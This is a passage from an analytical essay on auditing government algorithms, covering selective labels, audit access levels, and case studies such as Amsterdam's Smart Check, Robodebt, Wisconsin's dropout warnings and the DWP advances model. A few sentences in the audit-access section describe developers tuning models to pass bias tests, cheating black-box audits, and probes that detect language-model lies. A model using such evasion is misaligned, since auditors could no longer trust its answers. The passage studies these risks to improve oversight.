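A real office could not fill in these tables, because its investigators learn the truth only about the 1,000 claims they open, not the other 9,000. This is the selective labels problem, which also affects bail research. The office can still calculate its precision, but recall also depends on how many errors it missed. If it has no information about the 9,000 unopened claims, that number could be anywhere from 0 to 9,000, so recall could be anywhere from about 4% to 100%.

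D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting the same problem at a company that made small loans, which had no repayment records for people it had refused. The problem is also common in government. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists studies in which it arose in child welfare, policing, student placement and financial auditing, among other fields.

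An office can still calculate some statistics when outcomes are missing. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that the share of each group that a system selects does not depend on the true outcomes, so the office can count it directly. For statistics that do, the paper considers predicting the missing outcomes with a second model. The audit is then only as good as those predictions, and the office cannot check them on claims it never opened. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) works out the range of results possible across all admissible assumptions about the missing outcomes. This avoids guessing, but the range may be too wide to be useful.

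The more direct remedy is to check some of the unflagged claims. Suppose investigators choose 600 of the 9,000 at random and find errors in 40, or 6.7%. The best estimate is then that the model missed 600 errors in total. Allowing for chance variation between samples, the usual 95% margin puts that total between about 420 and 780. Recall is therefore between about 34% and 49%, whereas without the sample it could have been anywhere from 4% to 100%.

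The sample is less informative about the smaller group. About 500 of the 600 claims would come from group A and 100 from group B. If 13 of those 100 contain errors, the model missed between about 100 and 290 errors in group B, so its recall there could be anywhere from 41% to 67%. To compare recall between the groups, auditors would have to check more claims from group B. The false positive rate is much more certain, because most unflagged claims are correct at either end of that range. In group B the rate would be about 18% to 20%, so even this small sample would confirm that honest people in group B are investigated far more often than those in group A.

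In this example, random checks would lead the office to investigate 560 people whose claims were correct and whom it had no particular reason to suspect. Investigators would also find fewer errors than if they had spent the time on the next-highest scores. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* describes the same conflict between goals in tax audits, where the agency wants to find unpaid tax, keep a reliable estimate for the whole population, avoid auditing people who have done nothing wrong, and distribute audits fairly.

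The investigators' findings may also be wrong. Chouldechova makes this point about criminal records, citing FBI statistics showing that US police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If the police catch offenders from one group more often, a comparison of error rates between groups may be misleading. A benefits investigator who sees a high score might similarly search that file harder and find more mistakes. The office could reduce this risk by mixing the random claims with the flagged ones and not telling investigators which are which.

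### Faults too rare for a sample

Suppose the office's software treats a blank end date for an old job as a sign that the claimant still works there, and that this fault affects 1 claim in 1,000, or 5,000 people in a country with five million claims. The chance that a random sample of 600 claims includes no cases of the fault is about 55% (0.999^600). The office would have to check about 3,000 claims to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once, and an investigator who did see it might record it as an ordinary mistake.

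Someone reading the software's rules might notice the faulty line at once. Auditors can also find the fault without reading the rules, by submitting an invented claim with a blank end date, but they first have to think of testing blank end dates. Reading the rules helps them decide what to test, though it helps less with a learned model, which may contain no such line. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that testers can prove a fault exists by finding an example, but without further assumptions, no finite number of tests can guarantee that there are none.

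Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that what an audit proves when it finds nothing depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose auditors presume that an office complies with the law unless the data show otherwise. A small sample seldom shows anything conclusively, so the office benefits from handing over as little data as possible. If auditors presume the opposite, the office has a reason to supply enough data to clear itself. New York City's Local Law 144, which requires yearly independent bias audits of automated hiring tools, asks for statistically significant results without specifying which presumption applies. Cen and Alur object that a statistical test can give significant evidence only against a presumption, so a fair employer that is presumed fair could not satisfy the requirement however much data it provided.

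### Testing what the policy changes

An accurate model can still make no difference if investigators ignore it, or do harm if it frightens eligible people away from claiming. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, therefore tells departments to examine whether, how far, how and why a system had its intended effects. It advises them to consider this as early as possible when designing the system, which is sensible because once every branch uses a model, there is no branch left to compare it with.

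The College of Policing, which sets standards for police in England and Wales, describes a randomised trial as the most robust method. If the benefits office had 40 branches, it could draw lots so that 20 started using the model in January and the rest in July. In the spring it could compare overpayments, appeals and abandoned claims between the two groups. Large differences would probably be due to the model. The comparison would fail if people near the branches without the model heard about it and changed their behaviour too.

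Randomisation can also get around selective labels. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether an arrested person must pay cash bail. In 948 of 1,891 hearings, chosen at random, the judge saw a risk score and a recommendation based mainly on age and criminal history. Nobody knows how the people who had to pay would have behaved if released without bail. But random assignment should put about the same number of people who would have offended in each half. If the judge releases ten fewer of them without bail in one half, he or she must have demanded bail from about ten more. The researchers could therefore compare mistakes between the two halves without knowing the total in either.

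The judge agreed with the tool's recommendation in 75.5% of cases after seeing it and in 69.9% of cases without seeing it, but seeing it did not reduce the judge's mistakes. Following the recommendation automatically would have led to more mistakes than the judge made in predicting missed court dates and new violent crime. In particular, it would have required bail from more people who would have caused no trouble. As D'Amour explains, the trial can only give a range for the tool acting alone, because nobody knows what would have happened to people whom the tool would have released but the judge did not. These are interim results from one county and one scoring tool, so they do not contradict the New York research, which tested a more complex model. They show why an audit should test the whole procedure, since nobody can tell from a score's accuracy what a judge will do with it.

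Governments that cannot draw lots can compare existing groups instead. Ben-Michael and colleagues cite studies that compared cases on either side of a score threshold, or places that adopted a system at different times. The benefits office could compare people who scored just below its threshold with those who scored just above it. This works if the two groups are otherwise alike, which the office would have to check. The office would also learn little about people with much higher scores.

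A trial's results also apply only to the period in which it ran. If the law, the job market or the claim form changes, a model trained on old claims may become less accurate, a problem known as *drift*. The College of Policing tells forces to keep monitoring risks after the initial tests, and Canada's directive on automated decisions sets monitoring requirements for federal institutions.

Monitoring takes patience because monthly figures are noisy. The benefits office flags about 83 claims a month, and with true precision of 40%, chance could produce anything from 29% to 51% in a given month. A fall to 31% in March would prove little, but an average of 31% from March to May would be a reason to investigate. Precision could also stay at 40% while the model got worse, if claimants began to make a new kind of mistake that it never flagged. To notice this, the office would need to check a small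 random sample of claims every month. It should also check that staff still record errors in the same way, since people may change what they record once managers set targets.

### What auditors can see

Casper and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access, which would allow auditors to learn different things about the benefits office.

| Access | What auditors receive | What they might learn |
|---|---|---|
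| Black-box | The model's answers to questions they choose | A claimant's score falls if her earnings are steady |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability behind each answer | Many claims fall just short of the threshold |
| White-box | The complete model, including the numbers it learned | Which combinations of facts the model uses, including ones nobody thought to test |
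| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents and the results of internal tests | Old investigation files came mostly from one city |

Cen and Alur argue that auditors should always have at least black-box access. The same data can produce models that behave differently, so auditors have to test the particular model that an office uses. Black-box tests also expose few trade secrets, and auditors can usually repeat them after the office replaces the model. But auditors cannot learn from them what the developers intended or whether they worked carefully. Around 2017, Facebook's formula for ranking posts gave an emoji reaction five times as much weight as a "like". The company discovered in 2019 that the formula was spreading angry and unreliable posts, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the formula might have made the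 company justify the weighting.

Casper and colleagues are less willing to rely on a model's answers alone. A model may pass simple tests for discrimination even though its internal reasoning is biased, and developers who know the tests can adjust the model to pass them. But Cen and Alur accept that auditors often need more than black-box access, so the two papers' positions are closer than they might seem.

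*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) simulated audits to measure how much more access helps. The researchers first trained 1,650 small models and used auditing programs with different amounts of access to estimate the gap, on a scale from 0 to 1, between each model's average predictions for two groups. When the auditing program was reasonably large, asking the model more questions reduced the average error in these estimates by 0.04 to 0.10. Seeing the model's internal calculations reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

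But when the developer cheated by returning the model's answer to another question, a program that saw only yes-or-no answers did no better than guessing, however many questions it asked. Internal access improved detection. An office could also prevent this kind of cheating by using the cryptographic methods that Kroll and colleagues recommend to prove that every answer came from the approved model. Internal access has limits too. In a third experiment, programs with full access to language models learned to detect one kind of lie almost perfectly, with an average AUC of 0.99, but scored only 0.67 on other kinds.

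The small models used invented data with five variables, so the exact figures will not apply to a benefits office. The first result also covers only the gap between average predictions. Auditors can measure that gap by querying the model more, because it does not depend on which claims really contain errors. They cannot learn how many errors the office missed this way, because only investigators who open the unflagged claims can find that out.

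The most independent investigators often have the least access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) gives an outside regulator as the typical investigator with black-box access, and an organisation that uses another company's model as the typical one with grey-box access. A benefits office that bought its model from a contractor might therefore be unable to examine it fully. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) adds that outsiders may notice problems in everyday use that developers never see in their tests, so an audit by the contractor alone would not be enough.

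*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors of the companies building the most advanced AI be given internal risk assessments, meeting notes and decision logs, and be allowed to interview staff about anything poorly documented. Government auditors would have similar reasons to ask for this access. They could discover from the benefits office's results that honest people in group B face over four times as many investigations. But they would have to read the minutes and talk to the managers to find out whether the managers knew this when they approved the model and, if so, why they accepted it.

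## What measurement has caught and missed in public programmes

Supporters of measurement-based oversight expect statistics on a rule's results to reveal its worst failures. Several governments have run algorithmic programmes long enough to test this. The evidence is mixed and depends heavily on what officials measured and what they did with the figures.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried harder than most cities to build a fair model. The model, Smart Check, scored welfare applications, and any that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting or visit their home. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of those cases, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and outperform its caseworkers.

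The most detailed account is Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The journalists designed tests, and the city ran them on its own records and sent back the totals. Other governments had measured much less. Rotterdam told the journalists it had never tested whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency said it had never audited its model for bias.

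Smart Check was a readable model that used 15 facts about each applicant. It did not use gender, nationality or ethnic background, but the designers knew that other facts might be correlated with these. Lighthouse Reports gives the following results for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
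| Share of all applicants whom it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing wrong whom it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and against Dutch applicants by the last. The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the flagged applications, at no risk to the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one.

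The city then changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less, and it did the reverse among cases that had not. The model therefore learned from data in which non-Western applicants had made fewer mistakes than in the original records. The reweighting almost eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants on the city's chosen measure. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and so did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other people.

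From June to August 2023, the city piloted the reweighted model on all incoming applications. The bias mostly reversed. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. Investigations increased, but investigators were barely more likely to find a problem than under the old process. The city had said in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register that it would decide after the pilot whether the new method was better for its residents. In late November 2023, it announced that it was shelving the project.

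Reading the model would probably not have revealed the reversed bias any sooner. The city could read it before the pilot and still did not expect the reversal. How often a model wrongly flags women depends on which women apply and what is in their files, as well as on the formula. But someone who understood the design could have predicted the extra investigations. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the people on benefit. Lighthouse Reports suggest that this made the threshold too low, which the city could easily have corrected. They found the reversed bias harder to explain.

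The pilot also had no comparison group, because the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening. Earlier figures showed that caseworkers had also wrongly investigated women more often than men, and apparently Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The city may therefore have abandoned a model that was no more biased than its own staff. To find out, it would have needed to keep screening some applications the old way.

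### Medical spending as a measure of illness

Amsterdam knew what it wanted to predict, even if its labels were subjective, whereas in a well-known US case the mistake was the choice of what to predict. US health systems use algorithms to select patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra help from nurses and doctors. Private companies sell most of these algorithms, but government agencies use similar ones. By industry estimates, such algorithms score about 200 million people a year.

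*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied an algorithm that scored patients' risk at a large academic hospital, using records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for enrolment in a care programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether the programme would help them.

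The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Its predictions were accurate for both Black and White patients, according to slides about the study in SCAN Health Plan's *Dissecting algorithmic bias*. An auditor who compared predicted with actual costs would have found little wrong.

The researchers compared the scores with patients' health instead. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8, although the algorithm treated them as equally needy. Correcting the difference would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The difference arose because Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally ill White patients. Across the whole sample, Black patients averaged 58% more chronic illnesses than White patients, but their care cost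 only 12% more.

Reading the algorithm's formula would not have revealed this problem, since every part of it could have been a sensible way to predict cost. A description of the design might have, because it would say that the algorithm predicted cost, not illness. But many people would still have accepted that choice, since sick people generally cost more to treat. Measurement was needed to show how badly the proxy worked for Black patients. The researchers could measure this only because they had the algorithm's data and objective, as well as medical records that its predictions did not depend on.

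In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer called for developers to run basic audits, including checks for "parity of predictions", before a product reaches patients. That is good advice, but this algorithm could have passed such a check if the auditors had tested its predictions of cost. To find the bias, auditors have to test for a different outcome from the one the algorithm predicts, and they need a reason to choose it. When the article appeared, Obermeyer's team was working with the developer to correct the problem.

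### Robodebt's savings and its legal basis

Robodebt, the Australian scheme Lazar uses as an example, had a rule so simple that anyone could follow it. The figures officials watched made the scheme look successful.

Australian benefits depend on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office reports income over a longer period, usually a year. From 2015, the welfare agency's computers compared the tax records with the income people had declared. If the two did not match and the person did not supply other evidence, such as old payslips, the system spread the tax office's figure evenly across the fortnights.

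Suppose a woman earned A$1,600 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly declaring no income. Her earnings of A$20,800 average A$800 a fortnight over the year. The system would calculate that she had failed to declare A$800 in each of the 13 fortnights when she was out of work, and bill her for money she did not owe. Averaging works for people whose pay is the same all year, but many people who need benefits have irregular pay.

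Ministers expected the scheme to save more than A$1 billion. A savings figure like this counts the woman's false debt as a success. If she paid because she had thrown away her payslips, it would count her payment the same as one from someone who had lied about their income. Officials could have exposed the false debts by picking a few hundred debts at random, obtaining the payslips from employers and counting the mistakes. But they could not have learned from any error rate whether the law allowed them to demand a debt based on an average.

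Lawyers could check whether Robodebt's averaging was lawful by comparing the rule with the statute, and some did. The royal commission into Robodebt reported in July 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that the proposed averaging did not fit the law. The scheme went ahead anyway and continued until late 2019, when the government conceded in court that a debt based on averaging was invalid. In May 2020 the government promised to refund A$721 million, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

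This is strong evidence that someone should check a rule against the law before a government uses it. It is weaker evidence that understanding protects people, because the lawyers who understood the problem lacked the power to stop the scheme, and those with that power let it continue.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin predicted how likely each pupil in the middle grades was to finish high school on time. Its Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) combined more than 40 facts about pupils and their schools and labelled each pupil low, moderate or high risk. High school counsellors used the labels to decide which new pupils needed attention first.

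In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) tested the predictions on about 215,000 pupils. Nearly 97% of pupils labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of those labelled high-risk. A supervisor who looked only at these figures would conclude that the system worked.

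The scores exaggerated the risk for most pupils, and more so for White pupils than for others. A lower score meant a higher risk, and among pupils with an actual 80% chance of graduating, White pupils scored around 0.35 and non-White pupils closer to 0.6. The scores were therefore more accurate for non-White pupils, but a school that helped the lowest-scoring pupils first would have put White pupils ahead of non-White pupils with the same real risk.

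To find out whether the labels helped pupils, Perdomo and colleagues compared those just on either side of the line between moderate and high risk. Among these 1,888 pupils, the high-risk label appeared to raise the chance of graduating on time by 4.8 percentage points. But the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 11.6, so the label may have had no effect.

The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) reported in April, using findings from before the study's publication, that the system had had no effect on pupils labelled high-risk. The September version of the study is less definite. It estimated a 4.8-point increase in graduation, but had too few pupils near the cutoff for the label to tell whether the increase was real. Such an increase would be valuable, as it is about the difference between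 a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. In an earlier US Department of Education trial in 73 schools, those with a warning system had slightly less chronic absence after a year, but the researchers found no effect on the other outcomes they measured.

Reading the model would not have revealed its effect on graduation, though reading the programme's plan might have raised doubts. The state recommended that schools start with high-risk pupils, but according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), it gave them no firm guidelines on how to help those pupils and did not systematically record what the schools did. Even a clear result would therefore have left the state unsure which kind of help had worked.

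The study also found that the state hardly needed individual predictions. It could use facts about schools and districts alone to identify a group of pupils at least as suitable for extra help, largely because Wisconsin is so segregated. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. Perdomo told García Mathewson (2023), in *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report*, that predictions for whole schools or districts would give the state a more practical way to raise graduation rates. Any parent or legislator can understand a list of struggling schools, so in this case the readable rule might also have been the more useful one.

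Wisconsin's education department, DPI, told school districts in a letter that it was pausing the system from 12 October 2023. It said it wanted to explore tools that met schools' current needs, and did not mention the research. Perdomo and colleagues formally published the study at a conference in June 2025. In August 2026 the department's web page for the system still listed the warnings as unavailable.

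### The UK's unpublished fairness analyses

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) measured whether its fraud model treated groups differently, but for several years it refused to publish the results. The model looks for fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances, which new claimants can ask for before their first regular payment. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* describes a July 2023 report by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog. The article says that DWP first used the model in 2021–22 and was running a weekly fairness analysis because of some evidence of bias involving older claimants.

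The legal charity Public Law Project complained in *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* that DWP had reported no "immediate concerns of discrimination" without publishing the analysis behind this. The charity later obtained an 11-page analysis from February 2024 through a freedom of information request. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the analysis showed statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. DWP had blacked out the details, and Tech Monitor says officials defended this by arguing that fraudsters could use them to manipulate the system. Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems, says committee* reports that DWP promised to publish its analysis of bias after criticism from Parliament's Public Accounts Committee.

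It did so in July 2025. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025 and reports two ratios for each group. The first compares how often the model referred people in that group to staff with how often it referred people in a comparison group. The second compares how often those referrals were correct, meaning that staff refused the advance.

| Group | Compared with | Referred by the model | Referral was correct |
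|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 times as often | 1.21 times as often |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Reported an illness | Reported no illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

DWP accepts that the model may refer one group more often if those referrals are correct more often. By this standard, it was satisfied with the results for people aged 16 to 24, but not for older people or non-UK nationals, and it decided to retrain the model. For people aged 66 and over, the first ratio was 49, but they made up only 0.1% of the cases.

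The model would look worse by Amsterdam's measure. It referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, and about the same share of each group's referrals was correct, so non-UK nationals were also more than twice as likely to be wrongly referred. This ratio must be higher than 2.8 for people aged 55 to 65, because a smaller share of their referrals was correct.

DWP nevertheless concluded that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination" and kept using the model. It pointed out that a person makes every decision, and that referral typically delayed payment of approved advances by only one day. It also estimated that the model was 2.9 times as good at finding fraud as a random check. DWP followed good practice in this comparison by mixing in cases that the model had scored as low risk, without telling staff which cases the model had referred.

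DWP's published tables give ratios but not the underlying rates, so readers cannot tell whether most referrals are right or wrong. Age is the only legally protected characteristic in the analysis. DWP did not analyse race, sex or legally defined disability because fewer than 70% of the people the model referred had given usable answers to its equality questions. DWP also withholds the system's architecture from its official transparency record. The campaign group Big Brother Watch says in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* that internal documents show disparities in DWP's pilot models too, and that DWP went to court to try to keep some details secret.

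In August 2026, the IMA, an official body that protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, closed its own inquiry. The IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) says that classified information from DWP assured the IMA that the model does not use nationality or anything similar as a risk factor. The IMA also considered the published assessment and other reports, and concluded that the model put EU citizens at no greater risk of disadvantage.

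That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the ratio of 2.27, at least for the year the ratio covers. A model that does not use nationality can still refer foreign nationals more often if it relies on something correlated with nationality, such as how long a person has had a UK bank account. A list of the model's inputs could not have revealed the disparity. Somebody would still have to examine the model to find the cause, because the ratios do not explain it.

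### New York City's hiring audits

DWP chose its own measures and when to publish them, but a law can take away both choices. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a summary of a yearly independent bias audit and tell applicants about the tool.

The audit has to report an *impact ratio* for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. For a tool that accepts or rejects applicants, the auditor works it out as follows:

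1. Calculate the *selection rate* for each group, which is the share of its applicants whom the tool accepts.
2. Find the group with the highest selection rate.
3. Divide every group's selection rate by that one.

Suppose a tool accepts 200 of 500 men and 120 of 400 women. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.75. If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

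The law does not set a minimum ratio. Many people use 0.8 as a guide, based on the "four-fifths rule" in 1978 federal guidelines. An employer in New York could publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool, though it might face a lawsuit under other anti-discrimination laws. DWP applied a version of the four-fifths rule, calling a disparity "notable" if the ratio fell below 0.80 or rose above 1.25.

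The impact ratio is easy to calculate because the auditor does not need to know who would have been good at the job. For the same reason, it does not measure whether the tool chooses suitable people. A program that picked applicants at random would have ratios close to 1. A tool could also have an excellent ratio for women while rejecting the best-qualified women and accepting the least qualified.

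In practice, few people have seen these ratios. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because it applies only to tools that largely determine or replace human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with no audit on its website may have no such tool, may have decided its tool is exempt, or may be ignoring the law.

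In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a report on the city's enforcement. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one not complying. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. The department relied mainly on complaints, but applicants rarely know that software rejected them, so they have little reason to complain.

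This failure shows that governments also have to check whether anyone carries out the audits, not that the audits are useless. A careful reader of the law could have predicted much of the trouble, because the law lets employers decide whether they need an audit.

### US federal tests and vendors' answers

The US federal government's testing rules for its own agencies come from M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. The memorandum calls an AI system *high-impact* if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or other significant effect on people's rights or safety. The benefits model in the earlier examples would probably qualify if a federal agency used it.

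Agencies had until April 2026 to meet minimum requirements for these systems. They must test a system before using it, in a way that reflects expected real-world results, and prepare plans to reduce the risks. They must also complete an impact assessment, monitor the system in use, train its operators, provide human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. If an agency cannot get a vendor's code, model or data, it must test the system another way, such as by sending it questions and examining the answers.

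These duties are broader than New York's, because a single ratio would not satisfy them, but they are also vaguer. The memorandum does not specify which error rates to calculate or what result would be good enough, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements in some circumstances. The memorandum replaced one from March 2024 that required agencies to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination in systems that affect people's rights, but it contains no separate duty of that kind. An agency could therefore test a model's overall accuracy thoroughly and never calculate the figures that revealed the problems in Amsterdam.

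Agencies that buy AI systems often begin with what the vendor tells them. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, April 2026) examines how much vendors disclose. The GovAI Coalition, a group of mostly state and local public bodies in the US, asks vendors to fill in a FactSheet with 23 open questions about their system, including how well it performs. The paper covers the 39 FactSheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025.

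Of the 39 FactSheets, 21 contained no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned a way of measuring performance. Some of the other FactSheets gave a number without enough information to interpret it, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". None of the reported results came from a publicly available set of test cases, so a buyer could not repeat a test or fairly compare two products. Vendors were also vague about the data they had used to train their systems, and 22 FactSheets received the lowest of three possible scores on this point.

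Vendors had little reason to say more. The FactSheets are voluntary, and many are public, so a vendor that admits a weakness reveals it to competitors. Some told the researchers they saw the form as a chance to advertise. One company answered the question about performance by saying its product cut report-writing time by 70% to 90%. That would interest a buyer, but it doesn't show whether the reports were correct. Public officials did not always want technical details either, and some said they only wanted to know how a product would solve their problem.

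Kuehnert and colleagues think the forms are still useful for starting a conversation with a vendor. An official can ask which cases the "90%" refers to and request a test on local cases. But the study covers only vendors who chose to fill in the form, and other vendors may disclose even less. A government that relies on the form alone has not measured the system or understood it.

### What each method found

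People found more of these failures by measuring than by reading the rules, usually when they measured something other than the figure the programme was meant to improve. The clearest exception is Robodebt, whose main fault was legal.

| Failure | What revealed it | What did not |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Check wrongly flagged some groups more often, and the pattern reversed in use | Error rates by group, first in tests and then in a live pilot | Being able to read the model |
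| A care programme overlooked sick Black patients | Comparing the health of patients with equal scores | Checking predictions of cost |
| Robodebt demanded debts without a legal basis | Comparing the rule with the statute | Savings figures |
| Wisconsin's warnings had no clear effect on graduation | Comparing pupils on either side of a threshold | The accuracy of the predictions |
| DWP's model referred non-UK nationals and people over 45 more often, without being right more often | Referral and outcome ratios by group | A list of the model's inputs |
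| Few New York employers published bias audits | Outsiders searching for the documents, and state auditors | Waiting for complaints |
| Vendors sold systems without showing how well they worked | Researchers scoring the completed forms | Asking vendors to report on themselves |

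## What happens to measures that become targets

Outsiders produced many of the figures that exposed failures in these programmes, and no official's pay or promotion depended on them. A government that oversaw algorithms by measuring their results would collect such figures routinely and act on them. Managers would then have reasons to want good results, and developers might train the next version of a system on the same data. The case for measuring results depends on whether the figures would stay accurate under those conditions.

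### Two laws from the 1970s

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, stated the better-known law about measures that become targets at a conference in Sydney in 1975. Around 1970, the Bank's researchers had found a fairly stable relationship between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. If it lasted, the Bank could control the growth of money through interest rates and stop limiting bank lending directly. The authorities adopted a new approach in 1971. In *Problems of Monetary Management*, Goodhart (1984) called the experience "troublesome and at times unhappy". Money grew much faster than the relationship predicted, partly because banks now competed for deposits by offering higher interest rates.

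Goodhart's law is that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone tries to use it for control. Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's Law* (2018) that he meant it as a joke, but it reflected a serious pattern he had noticed. The economic shocks of 1973 and 1974 might have weakened many statistical relationships, yet the breakdowns seemed worst in those involving quantities that governments had chosen as targets.

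Slee (2019), in *The incompatible incentives of private sector AI*, gives the popular version of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". This is broader than what Goodhart said. In the case he described, the Bank could still count money correctly, but the count no longer had the same relationship with the rest of the economy.

Donald Campbell, a US psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, reached a similar conclusion in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). He thought that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it monitors. He compared vote counts in Chicago with the census. Officials protected the vote with elaborate precautions, while the census had few, which were easy to evade. But people trusted the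 census more, and Campbell thought they were right, because votes decided who got jobs, money and power. He admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

Neither law specifies how a measure goes wrong. This can happen in several ways, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

### Luck in the best score

Choosing by a measure can give disappointing results even if everyone behaves well. Suppose a benefits office tests several learned models on a small sample of claims and buys the one with the highest score. Each score reflects the model's true quality plus luck in which claims were sampled. The model with the highest score is probably good, but luck probably raised its score too.

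Statisticians describe how widely a quantity varies by its *variance*, σ². If the noise is independent of quality and both follow a bell curve, then:

expected true quality = score × σ²(quality) / [σ²(quality) + σ²(noise)]

To estimate how much better than average a model is, the office should multiply the model's score above average by the fraction of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the models. If quality and noise vary equally, that fraction is one half, so the office should expect a model that scores 2 points above average to be only 1 point better than average. Testing each model on four times as many claims cuts the noise variance to a quarter and raises the fraction to 0.8, so the office should then expect a model with the same score to be about 1.6 points better.

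Luck matters more when there are more models to choose from. If quality and noise both have a standard deviation of 1 point, the best score overstates the winner's quality by an average of about 0.8 points among 5 models and about 1.6 points among 50.

This problem is fairly mild, because the model with the highest score is still the most likely to be the best. The office can also get a fair estimate of that model's quality by testing it again on new claims.

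### Broken proxies and gaming

A new sample doesn't help when the measure no longer reflects what matters. Suppose the office wrongly refuses claims from 500 people a year, and 300 of them appeal. Managers use the number of appeals as a proxy for mistakes, which is reasonable while people appeal at a steady rate. They try several versions of the refusal letter and keep the one with the fewest appeals. That version happens to mention the right of appeal only on the back page, and now only 100 of the 500 people appeal.

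Appeals by people the office wrongly refused have fallen by two-thirds, but the office makes as many mistakes as before. Nobody lied, and a more careful count of the appeals would show the same fall. Robodebt's savings figures were a bad proxy from the start because they counted false debts as successes.

*Gaming* means deliberately improving a figure while knowing that this neglects, or even harms, what the figure stands for. A manager who chose the letter because it hid the right of appeal would be gaming the measure. The appeal figures would be the same whatever the manager's reason, so a supervisor would need other evidence, such as emails or interviews, to find out why the manager chose the letter.

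### Targets in English hospitals

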